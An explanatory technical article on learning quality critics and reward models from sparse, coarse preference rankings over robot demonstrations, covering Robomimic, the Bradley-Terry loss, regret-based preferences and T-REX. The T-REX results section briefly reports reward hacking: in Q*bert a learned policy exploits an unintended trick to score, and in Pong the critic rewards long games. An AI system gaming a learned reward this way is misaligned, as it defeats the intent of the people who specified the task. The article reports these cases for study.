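# Learning quality critics from sparse, coarse preference rankings over trajectories

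## What a quality critic is and why its labels are sparse and coarse

A quality critic is a learned model that scores how well a person or robot carried out a stretch of behaviour. Robot learning researchers build these critics because the recordings robots learn from vary widely in quality, and grading all of them by hand takes too long.

In a typical case, several people remotely control a robot arm to pick up a square nut and place it on a peg, and all of them succeed. One person moves straight to the nut, grips it and lowers it onto the peg. Another jitters on the way, misses the first grip, detours around the peg and takes twice as long. An automatic check of whether the nut is on the peg scores both the same, but most people watching the two videos would prefer the first. A quality critic should reproduce such preferences, including for recordings that nobody has watched.

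A trajectory is the full record of one attempt. It is a sequence of observations, such as camera images and joint positions, and usually includes the actions as well. A segment is a short contiguous piece of a trajectory, such as the moment the gripper closes on the nut. The demonstrator is whoever produced the trajectory, which can be a person or a policy, meaning a rule that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. Demonstrators also differ in style. One may always approach the nut from the left and another from the right, and neither habit makes the result better, so a critic that prefers one approach has learned to recognise the demonstrator instead of judging quality.

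The simplest way to turn demonstrations into a policy is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy by supervised learning to copy the demonstrated actions. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) write the objective as minimising the average of ‖π(s) − a‖², where s is the observed state, a the demonstrator's action and π(s) the policy's. The formula doesn't depend on whether a was a good action, so a wobble counts as much as a clean approach. If two people do opposite things in the same state, the squared error is smallest halfway between them, which may be a movement neither would make. A cloned policy also meets situations that differ from its training data, and its deviations compound, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) explain in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making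 Tasks*.

A researcher can use a critic to score the demonstrations and clone only the better ones. The critic can also serve as a reward model, a learned scoring function used as the objective when training a policy. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, define a reward model for robots as a function that takes the observations and a task instruction and returns a numerical score at each time step for how well the behaviour fits the instruction. A quality critic differs from the critic in actor-critic reinforcement learning, which estimates how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onwards.

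### The Robomimic data

The nut task, Square, comes from Robomimic, an open collection of demonstrations and learning code that Mandlekar and colleagues released with their study. Six operators used their smartphones to control simulated robot arms, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of Square. The Robomimic documentation lists all 300 as successful. Two operators were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and their demonstrations are grouped accordingly into three classes of 100, called better, okay and worse.

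These are classes of people. In the original study, Mandlekar and colleagues grouped the operators by proficiency and gave each demonstration its operator's class. Later work can obscure this. For example, *Learning to Discern*, in which Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained a quality critic on this data, describes the 300 demonstrations as labelled good, okay or bad by execution quality. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot policies that also uses the Robomimic data, correctly describes the classes in terms of operators.

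Each trajectory inherits its operator's label, so a clean run by an inexperienced operator is labeled "worse" and a fumble by an experienced one is labeled "better". Mandlekar and colleagues treat trajectory length as a proxy for quality, and it gives a rough idea of how much the two classes overlap. Better operators needed 185 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 46, while worse operators needed 357, with a standard deviation of 150. A "worse" demonstration one standard deviation shorter than its class average therefore takes 207 steps, which would look ordinary among the better ones. A critic trained on segments uses labels that have been inherited twice, first by the trajectory from its operator and then by the segment from its trajectory.

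The same study shows how the quality classes affect a policy. The table gives success rates on Square for plain behaviour cloning and for a version with a recurrent network, which remembers earlier steps.

| Demonstrations used | Mean length (steps) | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 worse | 357 | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 okay | 265 | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| 100 better | 185 | 58.7% | 66.0% |
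| 100 better and 100 worse | 271 | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| All 300 | 269 | 52.7% | 78.0% |

Plain cloning loses 12 points when the worse demonstrations are added to the better ones. This may be partly because slow demonstrations contain more steps. The worse operators supplied a third of the 300 trajectories but about 44% of the steps, while the better operators supplied 23% of the steps. The policy with memory gained 7 points from the same addition and did best of all on the full set. Poor demonstrations are therefore not always harmful, and discarding them can lower performance. Quality still matters for this policy, though. It reached 84.0% when trained on 200 demonstrations from a single proficient operator, more than it achieved with all 300 mixed ones.

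### What different labels cost

Suppose a researcher wants human judgements on the 300 Square demonstrations. The options differ widely in cost and in how much information they provide.

| Kind of label | What the judge provides | Judgements for 300 trajectories | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-frame score | A number at every step | About 80,700 | Little, if the judge is consistent |
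| Full ranking | An order from best to worst | Over 2,000 two-way comparisons | The size of the gaps |
| Pairwise choices | The better of two trajectories | One per pair, out of 44,850 possible pairs | The order of most other pairs |
| Three ordered classes | Good, okay or bad | 300 | The order within each class |
| Success or failure | Whether the nut is on the peg | 300, often automatic | All differences among successes |

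Fully ranking 300 trajectories takes at least log₂(300!) ≈ 2,041 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 300! possible orders and each comparison at best halves the number that remain.

A popular way to get per-frame scores without hand annotation is to compute them from each frame's position in the video. In *Robometer*, a general-purpose reward model for robots, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give frame t of a successful video with T frames the progress label t/T, which rises evenly from near 0 to 1. This formula doesn't make sense for failed attempts, where progress may go up and down, and annotating that progress by hand takes a lot of work. Even for successes, the label doesn't measure quality. The halfway frame gets 0.5 whether the demonstration is smooth or clumsy, even if the operator has just dropped the nut.

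Pairwise choices require less of the judge, who watches two behaviours and picks one. Zhang and colleagues distinguish them from evaluative feedback, in which a person watches the robot and reacts immediately to individual decisions. Some projects collect pairwise choices alongside other labels. In RoboArena, a distributed evaluation of robot policies that Tian and colleagues draw on, evaluators score every run from 0 to 100, pick the better run in a representative pair and explain their choice in writing. Researchers commonly turn pairwise choices into a training loss with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that A is preferred to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's.

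Three ordered classes are a coarse label because they leave the order within each class open. With 100 trajectories per class, 300 judgements order 30,000 of the 44,850 possible pairs, about two thirds. Robomimic ordered the same 30,000 pairs by grouping only six operators. But these pairs are far from independent. If one adequate operator were mistakenly put in the "worse" group, all 50 of that operator's demonstrations would rank below the other adequate operator's 50, giving 2,500 pairs an order that the operators' skill does not justify.

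Success or failure, the cheapest label, is useless for this particular data. All 300 demonstrations succeeded.

### Two meanings of "sparse" and of "dense"

Papers in this area use "sparse labels" to mean either that few of the available trajectories are labeled or that each trajectory gets a single label, however long it is. Kuhar and colleagues' labels are sparse in both senses, since they use labels for 150 of the 300 Square demonstrations and each label covers a whole demonstration. A project that labels every trajectory once, or scores every frame of only ten trajectories, could also call its labels sparse.

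"Dense" is just as ambiguous. Kuhar and colleagues call dense reward labels costly, meaning judgements at every step. In the next sentence they criticise an earlier method for needing a "dense ranking", meaning a complete order of the labelled trajectories. Such a ranking can still be sparse in the first sense, because it can have just one rank per trajectory.

A critic can score every frame even when some of its training labels only compare whole trajectories. Robometer does this, and Liang and colleagues call it a dense reward model because of its per-frame scores. Sparse labels also differ from "sparse rewards", which in reinforcement learning usually means rewards that arrive only when the robot completes the task, whether or not a human labelled anything.

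### How researchers measure a critic

If people judge three trajectories good, okay and bad, and a critic scores them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, the critic ranks the good one first but swaps the other two.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs with a clear human preference that the critic orders correctly. Here it is two out of three, or 0.67, and guessing would give 0.5 on average. Tian and colleagues measured it for three reward models and found 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, but only 0.52 to 0.62 for tool use, the hardest of their task categories.

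Kendall's tau uses the same pairs, but subtracts the number ordered wrongly from the number ordered correctly and divides by the total. In the example, this gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. A perfect order gives 1 and a fully reversed order gives −1. Without ties, tau is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so the two measures contain the same information. But coarse labels produce many ties, and the common variant tau-a keeps tied pairs in the denominator. Over all 300 Square demonstrations at once, a critic that separated the three classes perfectly would reach only 30,000/44,850, or 0.67. Tau values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers handle ties the same way.

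*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced value-order correlation, the rank correlation between a model's predicted values and the chronological order of the frames in a single expert video. If the predictions for four successive frames are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, the middle two are in the wrong order and the correlation is 0.8. Liang and colleagues use the same name for a Pearson correlation, which also depends on how evenly the values rise.

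The success rate of the trained policy is the most practical measure, but also the most indirect. Researchers train a policy on the demonstrations that the critic selected, run it many times and record how often it succeeds. The result can depend heavily on which version of the policy they report. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training, with 50 runs each time, and reported the best result, averaged over three training runs. When they instead chose the version with the lowest error on held-out data, or the last one, performance dropped by between 10% and 100% in relative terms. Finding the best version is much harder on a physical robot than in a simulator.

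### Why rising scores do not guarantee a correct ranking

Value-order correlation is popular because it requires only a successful video and its timestamps, with no human labels. But a model can do very well on it and still be useless for ranking trajectories. For example, a model that ignores the images and outputs the fraction of the video that has elapsed gets a perfect correlation of 1 on every video. It also gives every trajectory the same final score, so its final scores don't distinguish a smooth demonstration from a clumsy one, or a success from a failure.

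Real models come close to this. When Ma and colleagues gave a vision-language model (which takes images and text as input) the frames in their original order, it tended to output steadily rising values for every video, whatever its quality. Shuffling the frames largely solved the problem, because the model could no longer infer a frame's value from its position.

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 35 manipulation tasks, tests for the shortcut by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards. Values should rise in the first half and fall in the second, so a critic that only tracked elapsed time would score an average of zero across the two halves. The larger version of TOPReward, which uses the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete, had a value-order correlation of 0.94 on ordinary playback but only 0.25 when the reversed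 half was included. Given pairs of one successful and one failed run, it scored the successful run higher 59.8% of the time, not far above chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did well on all three tests, scoring 0.99, 0.96 and 90.4%.

Training on relevant robot data does not by itself remove the gap. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the general-purpose vision-language model Qwen3-VL on a dataset of robot failures and corrections. It reached a value-order correlation of 0.73 but a Kendall's tau of only 0.10. Robometer, fine-tuned on the same data, reached 0.88 and 0.80.

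Even without the clock shortcut, a model that tracked progress perfectly would score both nut demonstrations near 0 at the start and 1 at the end, because both operators finished the task. Those scores would not show how well each operator did it. Tian and colleagues give the example of a robot that lifts a lid and moves it towards the table as instructed, but knocks it into a bowl on the way. All three of their reward models gave this run high scores. The usual test data leaves out such cases. For example, *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), a paper on learning from retries, computes value-order correlation only on clean successes. It excludes runs with failures or recoveries, which are the runs where a critic has something to distinguish.

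A model can also learn to rank trajectories without human preferences. In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict how many seconds remain until the task is done. Seconds are a common unit for all trajectories, whereas a progress label is relative to its own video. To block the clock shortcut, they also sampled frames at irregular intervals and shuffled their order in training. On failed, suboptimal and successful runs of the same tasks, their model reached an average Kendall's tau of 0.704, against 0.655 for the best model trained with preferences and 0.292 for one trained on progress alone. On RoboValue, the smaller version of RynnValue had a lower value-order correlation than TOPReward, 0.73 against 0.94, but picked the successful run in 82.1% of pairs.

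## How a ranking becomes a training loss

A neural network learns by reducing a number called the loss, so training a critic on a ranking requires converting the ranking into a loss. Most methods that train critics on preferences compute this loss with the Bradley-Terry model. Training adjusts the critic's scores to make the judges' actual preferences more probable under the model.

### From two scores to a loss

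Suppose a judge prefers segment A to segment B. The critic scores each segment separately, giving s_A and s_B. The logistic function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) then turns the difference d = s_A − s_B into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the judge's label, which for a clear preference is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice:

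loss = −log σ(s_A − s_B)

If the critic scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference is σ(0.8) − 1 = −0.31. Gradient descent therefore raises A's score and lowers B's, in proportion to 0.31.

If the judge had preferred B, the loss would be 1.17 and training would pull the scores the other way with a strength of 0.69. Mistakes therefore have more influence than correct predictions, and a pair that the critic already orders correctly by a gap of 5 has almost no influence (0.007). A critic that gives everything the same score has a loss of log 2 on every pair, which is about 0.69 and matches the strength above only by coincidence.

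### Adding up steps or scoring the whole segment

The loss doesn't depend on how the critic computes its scores, and researchers use two main forms of critic. In one, the critic gives every step a reward, and the sum is the segment's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained a network of this kind on human comparisons of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applied the same sum to ranked demonstrations. Its method, T-REX, computes rewards from observations alone, so it doesn't need recorded actions.

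Suppose A's score of 1.2 is the sum of four step rewards, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss pushes all four rewards up equally, with a strength of 0.31, even if the gripper wobbled during one of the steps. The network can learn that wobbling is bad only from other pairs, in which wobbles appear more often in the losing trajectory.

Kuhar and colleagues instead score the segment as a whole. An encoder compresses it into a vector, called an embedding, and the critic maps this vector to a single number. This score can depend on how the steps fit together, whereas a plain sum adds up scores given to each step in isolation. But a single score for the segment doesn't provide the per-step rewards that reinforcement learning normally uses.

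In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the general model scores an embedding of the whole trajectory, and the sum over steps is a special case. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes an intermediate form, which scores everything observed up to each step and adds up those scores, so a step's contribution can depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the robot had already dropped the object.

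### What three classes supply

Kuhar and colleagues train on 150 labelled trajectories, 50 each of good, okay and bad. Pairing trajectories from different classes gives 3 × 50 × 50 = 7,500 labelled pairs. The other 3,675 of the 150 × 149/2 = 11,175 possible pairs are within a class and have no label.

Sorting 150 trajectories into three classes of 50 orders two thirds of the pairs but supplies only about a quarter of the information in a complete ranking. Specifying the complete order takes log₂(150!) ≈ 873 bits, or answers to 873 perfectly informative yes-or-no questions. The three classes supply about 230 bits, and the other 643 specify the order within the classes.

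One could treat two trajectories from the same class as a tie. Christiano and colleagues let judges declare two clips equally good, and count that answer as half a preference for each clip. They discard pairs that the judge cannot compare. For a tie between clips with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the loss is 0.77, and a gradient of magnitude 0.19 on each score pulls the two together.

The second treatment fits coarse classes better. A judge who calls two demonstrations good may still think one is better, and treating them as tied would train the critic to ignore any real differences between them. Kuhar and colleagues avoid this by only comparing demonstrations from different classes.

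When judges do report ties, a model can give them their own probability. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes Davidson's version of the model, in which a tie is most likely when the two scores are equal. An extra parameter, ν, sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give a 47% chance that the judge prefers A, 32% for a tie and 21% for B. If the judge does choose, the probability of A is still 0.69. Leaving ties out of the model can distort the estimated strength of preferences, according to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024).

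With no labels to rank demonstrations within a class, the critic orders them using only what it learned from pairs across classes. If good demonstrations jitter less than okay ones, the critic will probably score the smoother of two good demonstrations higher, which seems sensible. But if the okay operators also happened to approach the nut from the left, the critic might instead rank good demonstrations by their direction of approach. Both critics could have the same training loss. This is a real risk with the Robomimic data because each class comes from only two operators.

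Some evidence suggests that critics can extend a ranking beyond the trajectories it covers. Brown and colleagues found that their learned rewards predicted the returns (total true rewards) of trajectories that were much better than any in the training set. They think this is probably because the large number of pairwise constraints limits overfitting. However, the simulated robot demonstrations in their study were fully ranked, which gave the critic far more information about small differences than three classes provide.

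### What the loss leaves undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons wouldn't determine some properties of the scores, the simplest of which is their zero point. Adding 10 to every segment's score doesn't change the differences between scores, so it doesn't change the predictions. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mark the border between good and bad, and a researcher who wants such a border has to set it using labelled examples.

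When rewards are summed, adding a constant c to every step raises a segment's sum by c times its number of steps. This cancels if both segments are equally long. Otherwise the difference between the sums changes by c(L_A − L_B), where L_A and L_B are the lengths, so the critic can use length to fit the rankings. In Square, the better demonstrations average 185 steps and the worse ones 357. A critic that gave every step −0.01 regardless of its input would score two demonstrations of these lengths −1.85 and −3.57, and so predict an 85% chance that a judge prefers the shorter one. It would often be right, but it would have learned nothing about quality except speed.

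*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) defines a segment's value as the average of its step values. Adding a constant to every step then raises all segments' values equally, whereas with a sum it would raise longer segments' values more. But averaging also ignores duration, so a demonstration that takes twice as long with the same average step value gets the same score, even if the extra time was wasted.

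The constant matters more when the critic serves as a reward model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to each step's reward makes it +1, and the best policy is then never to finish. Yet comparisons between segments of equal length fit both reward functions equally well.

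Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiments, where summed-reward learning performed catastrophically without a workaround. One common workaround is to make every episode the same length. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to have a mean of zero, and *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) requires all trajectory scores to have the same sign. The researchers chose these conventions, and the comparisons provide no basis for preferring one over another.

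The scale of the scores is also undetermined. A more general version of the model predicts that the rater prefers A with probability σ(β(s_A − s_B)), where β describes how reliably the rater follows the scores. As Agnihotri and colleagues explain, a rater with β = 0 answers at random, while one with very large β always picks the higher score. Doubling β and halving all scores leaves every prediction unchanged. A gap of 0.8 therefore means 69% agreement if β = 1, but 92% if β = 3. Because the scale is undetermined, Brown and colleagues divide the output of each of their five separately trained reward networks by its standard deviation before averaging them.

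When people judge individual pairs, their inconsistency helps determine the product of β and the score gap. If they choose A over B 69% of the time, a gap of 0.8 with β = 1 fits best. Coarse classes provide no such information, because every good trajectory beats every okay one. If a critic already separates the classes, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss. A gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.31, a gap of 5 gives 0.007, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005.

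If each trajectory had its own freely adjustable score, no finite set of scores would minimise the loss. A finite solution exists only when every split of the trajectories into two groups leaves each group with at least one win against the other. Coarse classes fail this condition because no bad trajectory beats a good one. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) restores a unique solution by adding a penalty. For a neural network, regularisation or early stopping has a similar effect. The resulting score gap between "good" and "okay" depends partly on these settings, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much better the judges found the good trajectories.

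Knox and colleagues show why it matters that rankings leave out how far apart outcomes are. Suppose a safe action always earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risky action is better on average only if the win is worth more than 10. But a perfectly consistent judge who prefers larger rewards will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss third whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so the ranking alone is not enough to determine which action is better on average.

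### Allowing for random answers

In the basic model, a judge almost never picks the worse segment when the gap is large, but real judges sometimes press the wrong key or look away even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random. Half of those random answers would favour A, so the predicted probability of A becomes 0.9σ(d) + 0.05. In the worked example, this lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.67.

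The allowance matters most when the critic scores one trajectory far above the other and the label disagrees. If the critic scores A above B by 8 but the judge chose B, the basic loss is 8.0 and pulls the scores together with a strength of almost 1. With the allowance, the loss is 3.0 and the strength is only 0.006. An isolated labeling mistake then has little effect on the critic, but a correct label has just as little effect when the critic's scores are wrong.

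Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers any given comparison at random, to account for lapses in attention. This assumption is less suited to class labels, because one mislabeled trajectory puts many pairs in the wrong order at once.

### Do people add up rewards?

The summed form also assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues dispute this and propose that people instead judge segments by regret, meaning how far the behaviour departs from the best possible behaviour.

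Let V*(s) be the total reward that an optimal policy would collect from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, then

regret = V*(start) − (reward collected in the segment + V*(end))

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. In one segment it moves two steps closer, and in another it moves two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts a 50% preference for each. The first segment has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Applying the logistic function to the difference in regret gives a 98% preference for the first segment, which is surely closer to what most people would say.

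The two models agree if both segments start in the same state, run until the task ends and involve no randomness. The choice between them may therefore matter little for class labels on complete attempts, but it becomes important when researchers cut the trajectories into segments that start and stop midway.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and usually lost a small number for each move. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

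The researchers had set the true rewards, so they could calculate each route's summed reward and regret and check which predicted the choices better. On held-out choices, the average loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. Regret was better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. These losses correspond to giving the actual choice a typical probability of 0.54 using summed reward and 0.57 using regret.

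The difference was clearer when they learned reward functions from the choices. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model succeeded more often with roughly 20 to 90. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited preferences generated by regret identify the optimal policies, which isn't always true of preferences generated by summed reward.

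*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) supports the finding with new experiments on similar grid tasks, though it shares several authors with the earlier study. The table shows how often each model predicted the route that people chose in the control groups, where nobody had tried to steer their judgement.

| Control group | Participants | Summed reward | Regret |
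|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery task, "Which shows better behavior?" | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
| Delivery task, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery task, same question, second group | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Space-travel task | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret did better in all four groups, though three were very small. People could also learn to judge by either regret or summed reward, and after training, about 75% of their choices matched the model they had been taught. But when asked how often they agreed with the rule they had been taught, those trained on regret averaged 6.3 on a seven-point scale, while those trained on summed reward averaged 4.2.

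Some evidence also comes from robotics. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports a study with five volunteers. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the segment with the lower summed reward because the other looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed both totals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites Knox and colleagues to justify simulating human preferences over whole trajectories instead of using summed rewards on short segments.

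One weakness of the regret model is that judges may not know what optimal behaviour looks like. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) raise this objection in *SP3O* and propose a compromise, in which people add the reward within a segment to a rough estimate of how well the policy they are watching will do afterwards. Like the regret model, this favours a robot that is approaching its goal, but the judge only needs to extrapolate from what is on the screen. Their main experiments compare training algorithms, so they don't settle which model describes people best.

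Regret seems the more natural target for a quality critic, since asking how well something was done is close to asking how far it fell short of the best behaviour. Regret is hard to calculate on a real robot because it requires an estimate of the optimal values. A critic that gives each segment a single score avoids this calculation and can learn either quantity, if its input shows what the judge was responding to.

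The judge's response also depends on the question. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", the accuracy of the summed-reward model rose from 54.8% to 65.2%. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference, perhaps because people were already judging that way. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* replaces the single question about overall quality with separate questions about aspects such as speed and safety. The critic receives the name of the aspect along with the trajectory, so a fast but careless demonstration can win on speed and lose on safety.

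## Training on segments when only whole trajectories are labelled

A critic that scores segments needs ranked segments to learn from, but judges have usually ranked only whole trajectories. The common solution is to cut a random segment from each of two ranked trajectories and train the critic to score the one from the better trajectory higher, without checking whether that segment is actually better.

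Training on segments greatly increases the amount of training data. An average "better" demonstration of Square, at 185 steps, contains 136 different segments of 50 steps, and an average "worse" one, at 357 steps, contains 308. Comparing the two gives 136 × 308 = 41,888 pairs of segments. The labels on these pairs are all copies of one judgement, so they add no new information about what the judge values. But the pairs give the network more varied input, which makes it harder to fit the ranking by memorising a few recordings.

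### From a dozen runs to thousands of pairs

Brown and colleagues used inherited labels in T-REX. The method repeatedly picks two ranked demonstrations and cuts a segment of the same length from each. It trains the critic with the summed Bradley-Terry loss, treating the segment from the higher-ranked demonstration as the winner. Equal lengths stop the critic from using duration to fit the labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy to maximise the learned reward.

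The first tests used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task was to move forward as fast as possible. To get demonstrations, Brown and colleagues saved a reinforcement learning agent at regular intervals during training, recorded a 1,000-step run each time, and kept only the worst 9 to 40 runs, ranked by their true reward. From these they sampled 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments. The best of the nine Hopper runs they kept covered a distance of 3.7, while the policy trained on the learned reward covered 15.1, close to the 15.9 of an agent trained on the true reward. On Ant, the best of the 40 runs covered 54.6, while the policy trained on the learned reward covered only 7.3.

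For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues ranked 12 runs, which takes at most 66 comparisons. In seven of the games, they turned these into 6,000 pairs of segments, each 50 to 100 observations long. They improved the results by requiring the better run's segment to start no earlier than the worse run's. Without this rule, some pairs would compare the start of a better run with a late stage of a worse one, where the worse player may have got further in the game.

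The table shows the scores, averaged over 30 games for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, but a high score didn't always mean the critic had learned the right reward. In Q*bert, the policy found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. None of the demonstrations contained this trick, and the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. In Pong, the critic learned to reward long games that neither side clearly won. The policy still lost on average, though by less than the demonstrator.

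T-REX scored 0 on Hero. Brown and colleagues saw similar failures when they replaced the artificial demonstrations with games by novice human players. T-REX beat the best human in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge and less than half the best human score in Ms Pacman. They point out that all three failures were in maze games where the player must balance several objectives.

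Under the rule about starting times, the winning segment never starts earlier, so a reward that simply increased with elapsed time would never contradict the labels. The network received only four frames at a time, with the score and remaining lives hidden, so it would have had to infer the time from the picture. Some of the frames with the highest and lowest predicted rewards suggest that it learned something like this. In Breakout, the highest-reward frame showed many bricks destroyed, and the lowest showed none destroyed. In Space Invaders, the lowest was the very start of a game. Such a reward helps in games where getting further earns more points, but much less in Square, where every demonstrator finishes the task.

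### What inherited labels cost

Suppose 30% of the segments in a poor demonstration contain a visible flaw, and the other 70% look just like segments from a good demonstration. If the good demonstration has no flaws, 70% of the segment pairs carry no information about quality, and the critic can do no better than chance on them, with a loss of about 0.693 each. Even a perfect quality critic, with nearly zero loss on the other pairs, would have an average loss of about 0.7 × 0.693 ≈ 0.49. It would match only 65% of the labels, which is the informative 30% plus half of the remaining 70%.

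A critic can lower the loss further only by using cues that identify the demonstrator, such as a habit of approaching from the left. If it recognised the demonstrator from every segment, it could agree with all the labels and bring its loss close to zero. New segments from the same people wouldn't expose the problem, because the cues would work there too. A researcher who picked the critic with the lowest loss on such segments would pick the wrong one, which is one reason to test critics on unseen demonstrators.

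Good demonstrations usually contain some flaws too. If 10% of their segments are flawed, a clean segment from a good demonstration meets a flawed one from a poor demonstration in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of pairs, which are labelled wrongly. The label is therefore right in 27/34, or 79%, of pairs with one clean and one flawed segment, so the critic can still learn that flaws are bad. The best score gap between clean and flawed segments is now ln(27/7) = 1.35, whereas it could grow without limit when good demonstrations were flawless. But the signal is weak. A critic that doesn't recognise the demonstrator can reach a loss of 0.63 at best, not much better than the 0.69 it would get by guessing.

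In this example the critic learns the right order because flaws are more common in poor demonstrations than in good ones. For the same reason, it gives a low score to anything else that is more common in poor demonstrations, whether or not it is bad. For example, picking up a dropped nut is useful, but operators who never drop the nut don't need to do it, so most recovery segments inherit a bad label.

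*How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which collects lessons from a robot learning competition, describes the same difficulty in filtering data. A policy trained on a flawed demonstration learns the mistake along with the recovery, but removing the demonstration loses the recovery. One team, NUS-CLEAR, observed that undesirable behaviour can fill much of an imperfect trajectory while recoveries are rarer, so keeping the whole recording can do more harm than good. The paper recommends judging individual segments, which would avoid having to keep or remove the whole recording but would bring back the labelling work that inheriting trajectory labels was meant to save.

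### How long a segment should be

Segment length affects how often the inherited label is right. Suppose a 357-step demonstration is clean except for one 20-step fumble near the middle.

| Segment length | Segments that include part of the fumble | Largest possible share of fumbled steps in a segment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 8% | 100% |
| 50 steps | 22% | 40% |
| 100 steps | 46% | 20% |
| 357 steps (everything) | 100% | 6% |

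Longer segments reduce label noise but make the fumble harder to locate. With 10-step segments, 92% inherit a bad label although nothing went wrong in them, but a segment that does contain the fumble may contain little else that could explain the label. The whole trajectory always includes the fumble, but the critic has to find it among 337 ordinary steps.

Segments can be too short. When Brown and colleagues trained on short segments from the racing game Enduro, the resulting policy scored no points. When they instead used 2,000 pairs of complete runs, keeping one frame in every three to six, it scored 587. But whole trajectories can also cause problems. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* compared complete trajectories and says that the difficulty of assigning credit within them may have caused some of the noise in its results.

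Knox and colleagues tested segment lengths from 1 to 20 steps in 30 randomly generated versions of their delivery task. Their simulated judges assessed each segment directly, so no segment inherited its label from a whole trajectory. Longer segments mostly helped. When the judges compared summed rewards, Kendall's tau between segment length and the share of tasks solved nearly optimally, averaged over seven dataset sizes, was 0.80 without noise and 0.51 with noise. When they compared regret, tau was 0.25 without noise, which was not statistically significant, and 0.47 with noise, though the improvement in that case was small.

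These tests kept the number of comparisons fixed, so a dataset of 20-step segments contained 20 times as much behaviour as one of single steps. Assmus and colleagues instead fixed the total number of steps that the judge watches. They derived a limit on the error in estimating how good a policy is from judged segments, which holds with probability 1 − δ:

error ≤ (1/(1 − γ)) × √(L × ln(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

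Here L is the segment length and N is the total number of steps watched. The discount factor γ < 1 sets how quickly rewards lose value with delay, and ν is the judge's largest possible error in guessing what happens after a segment ends. The first term grows with L because longer segments mean there are fewer to average over. The second shrinks with L because the judge sees more and only has to guess about later rewards, which are discounted more.

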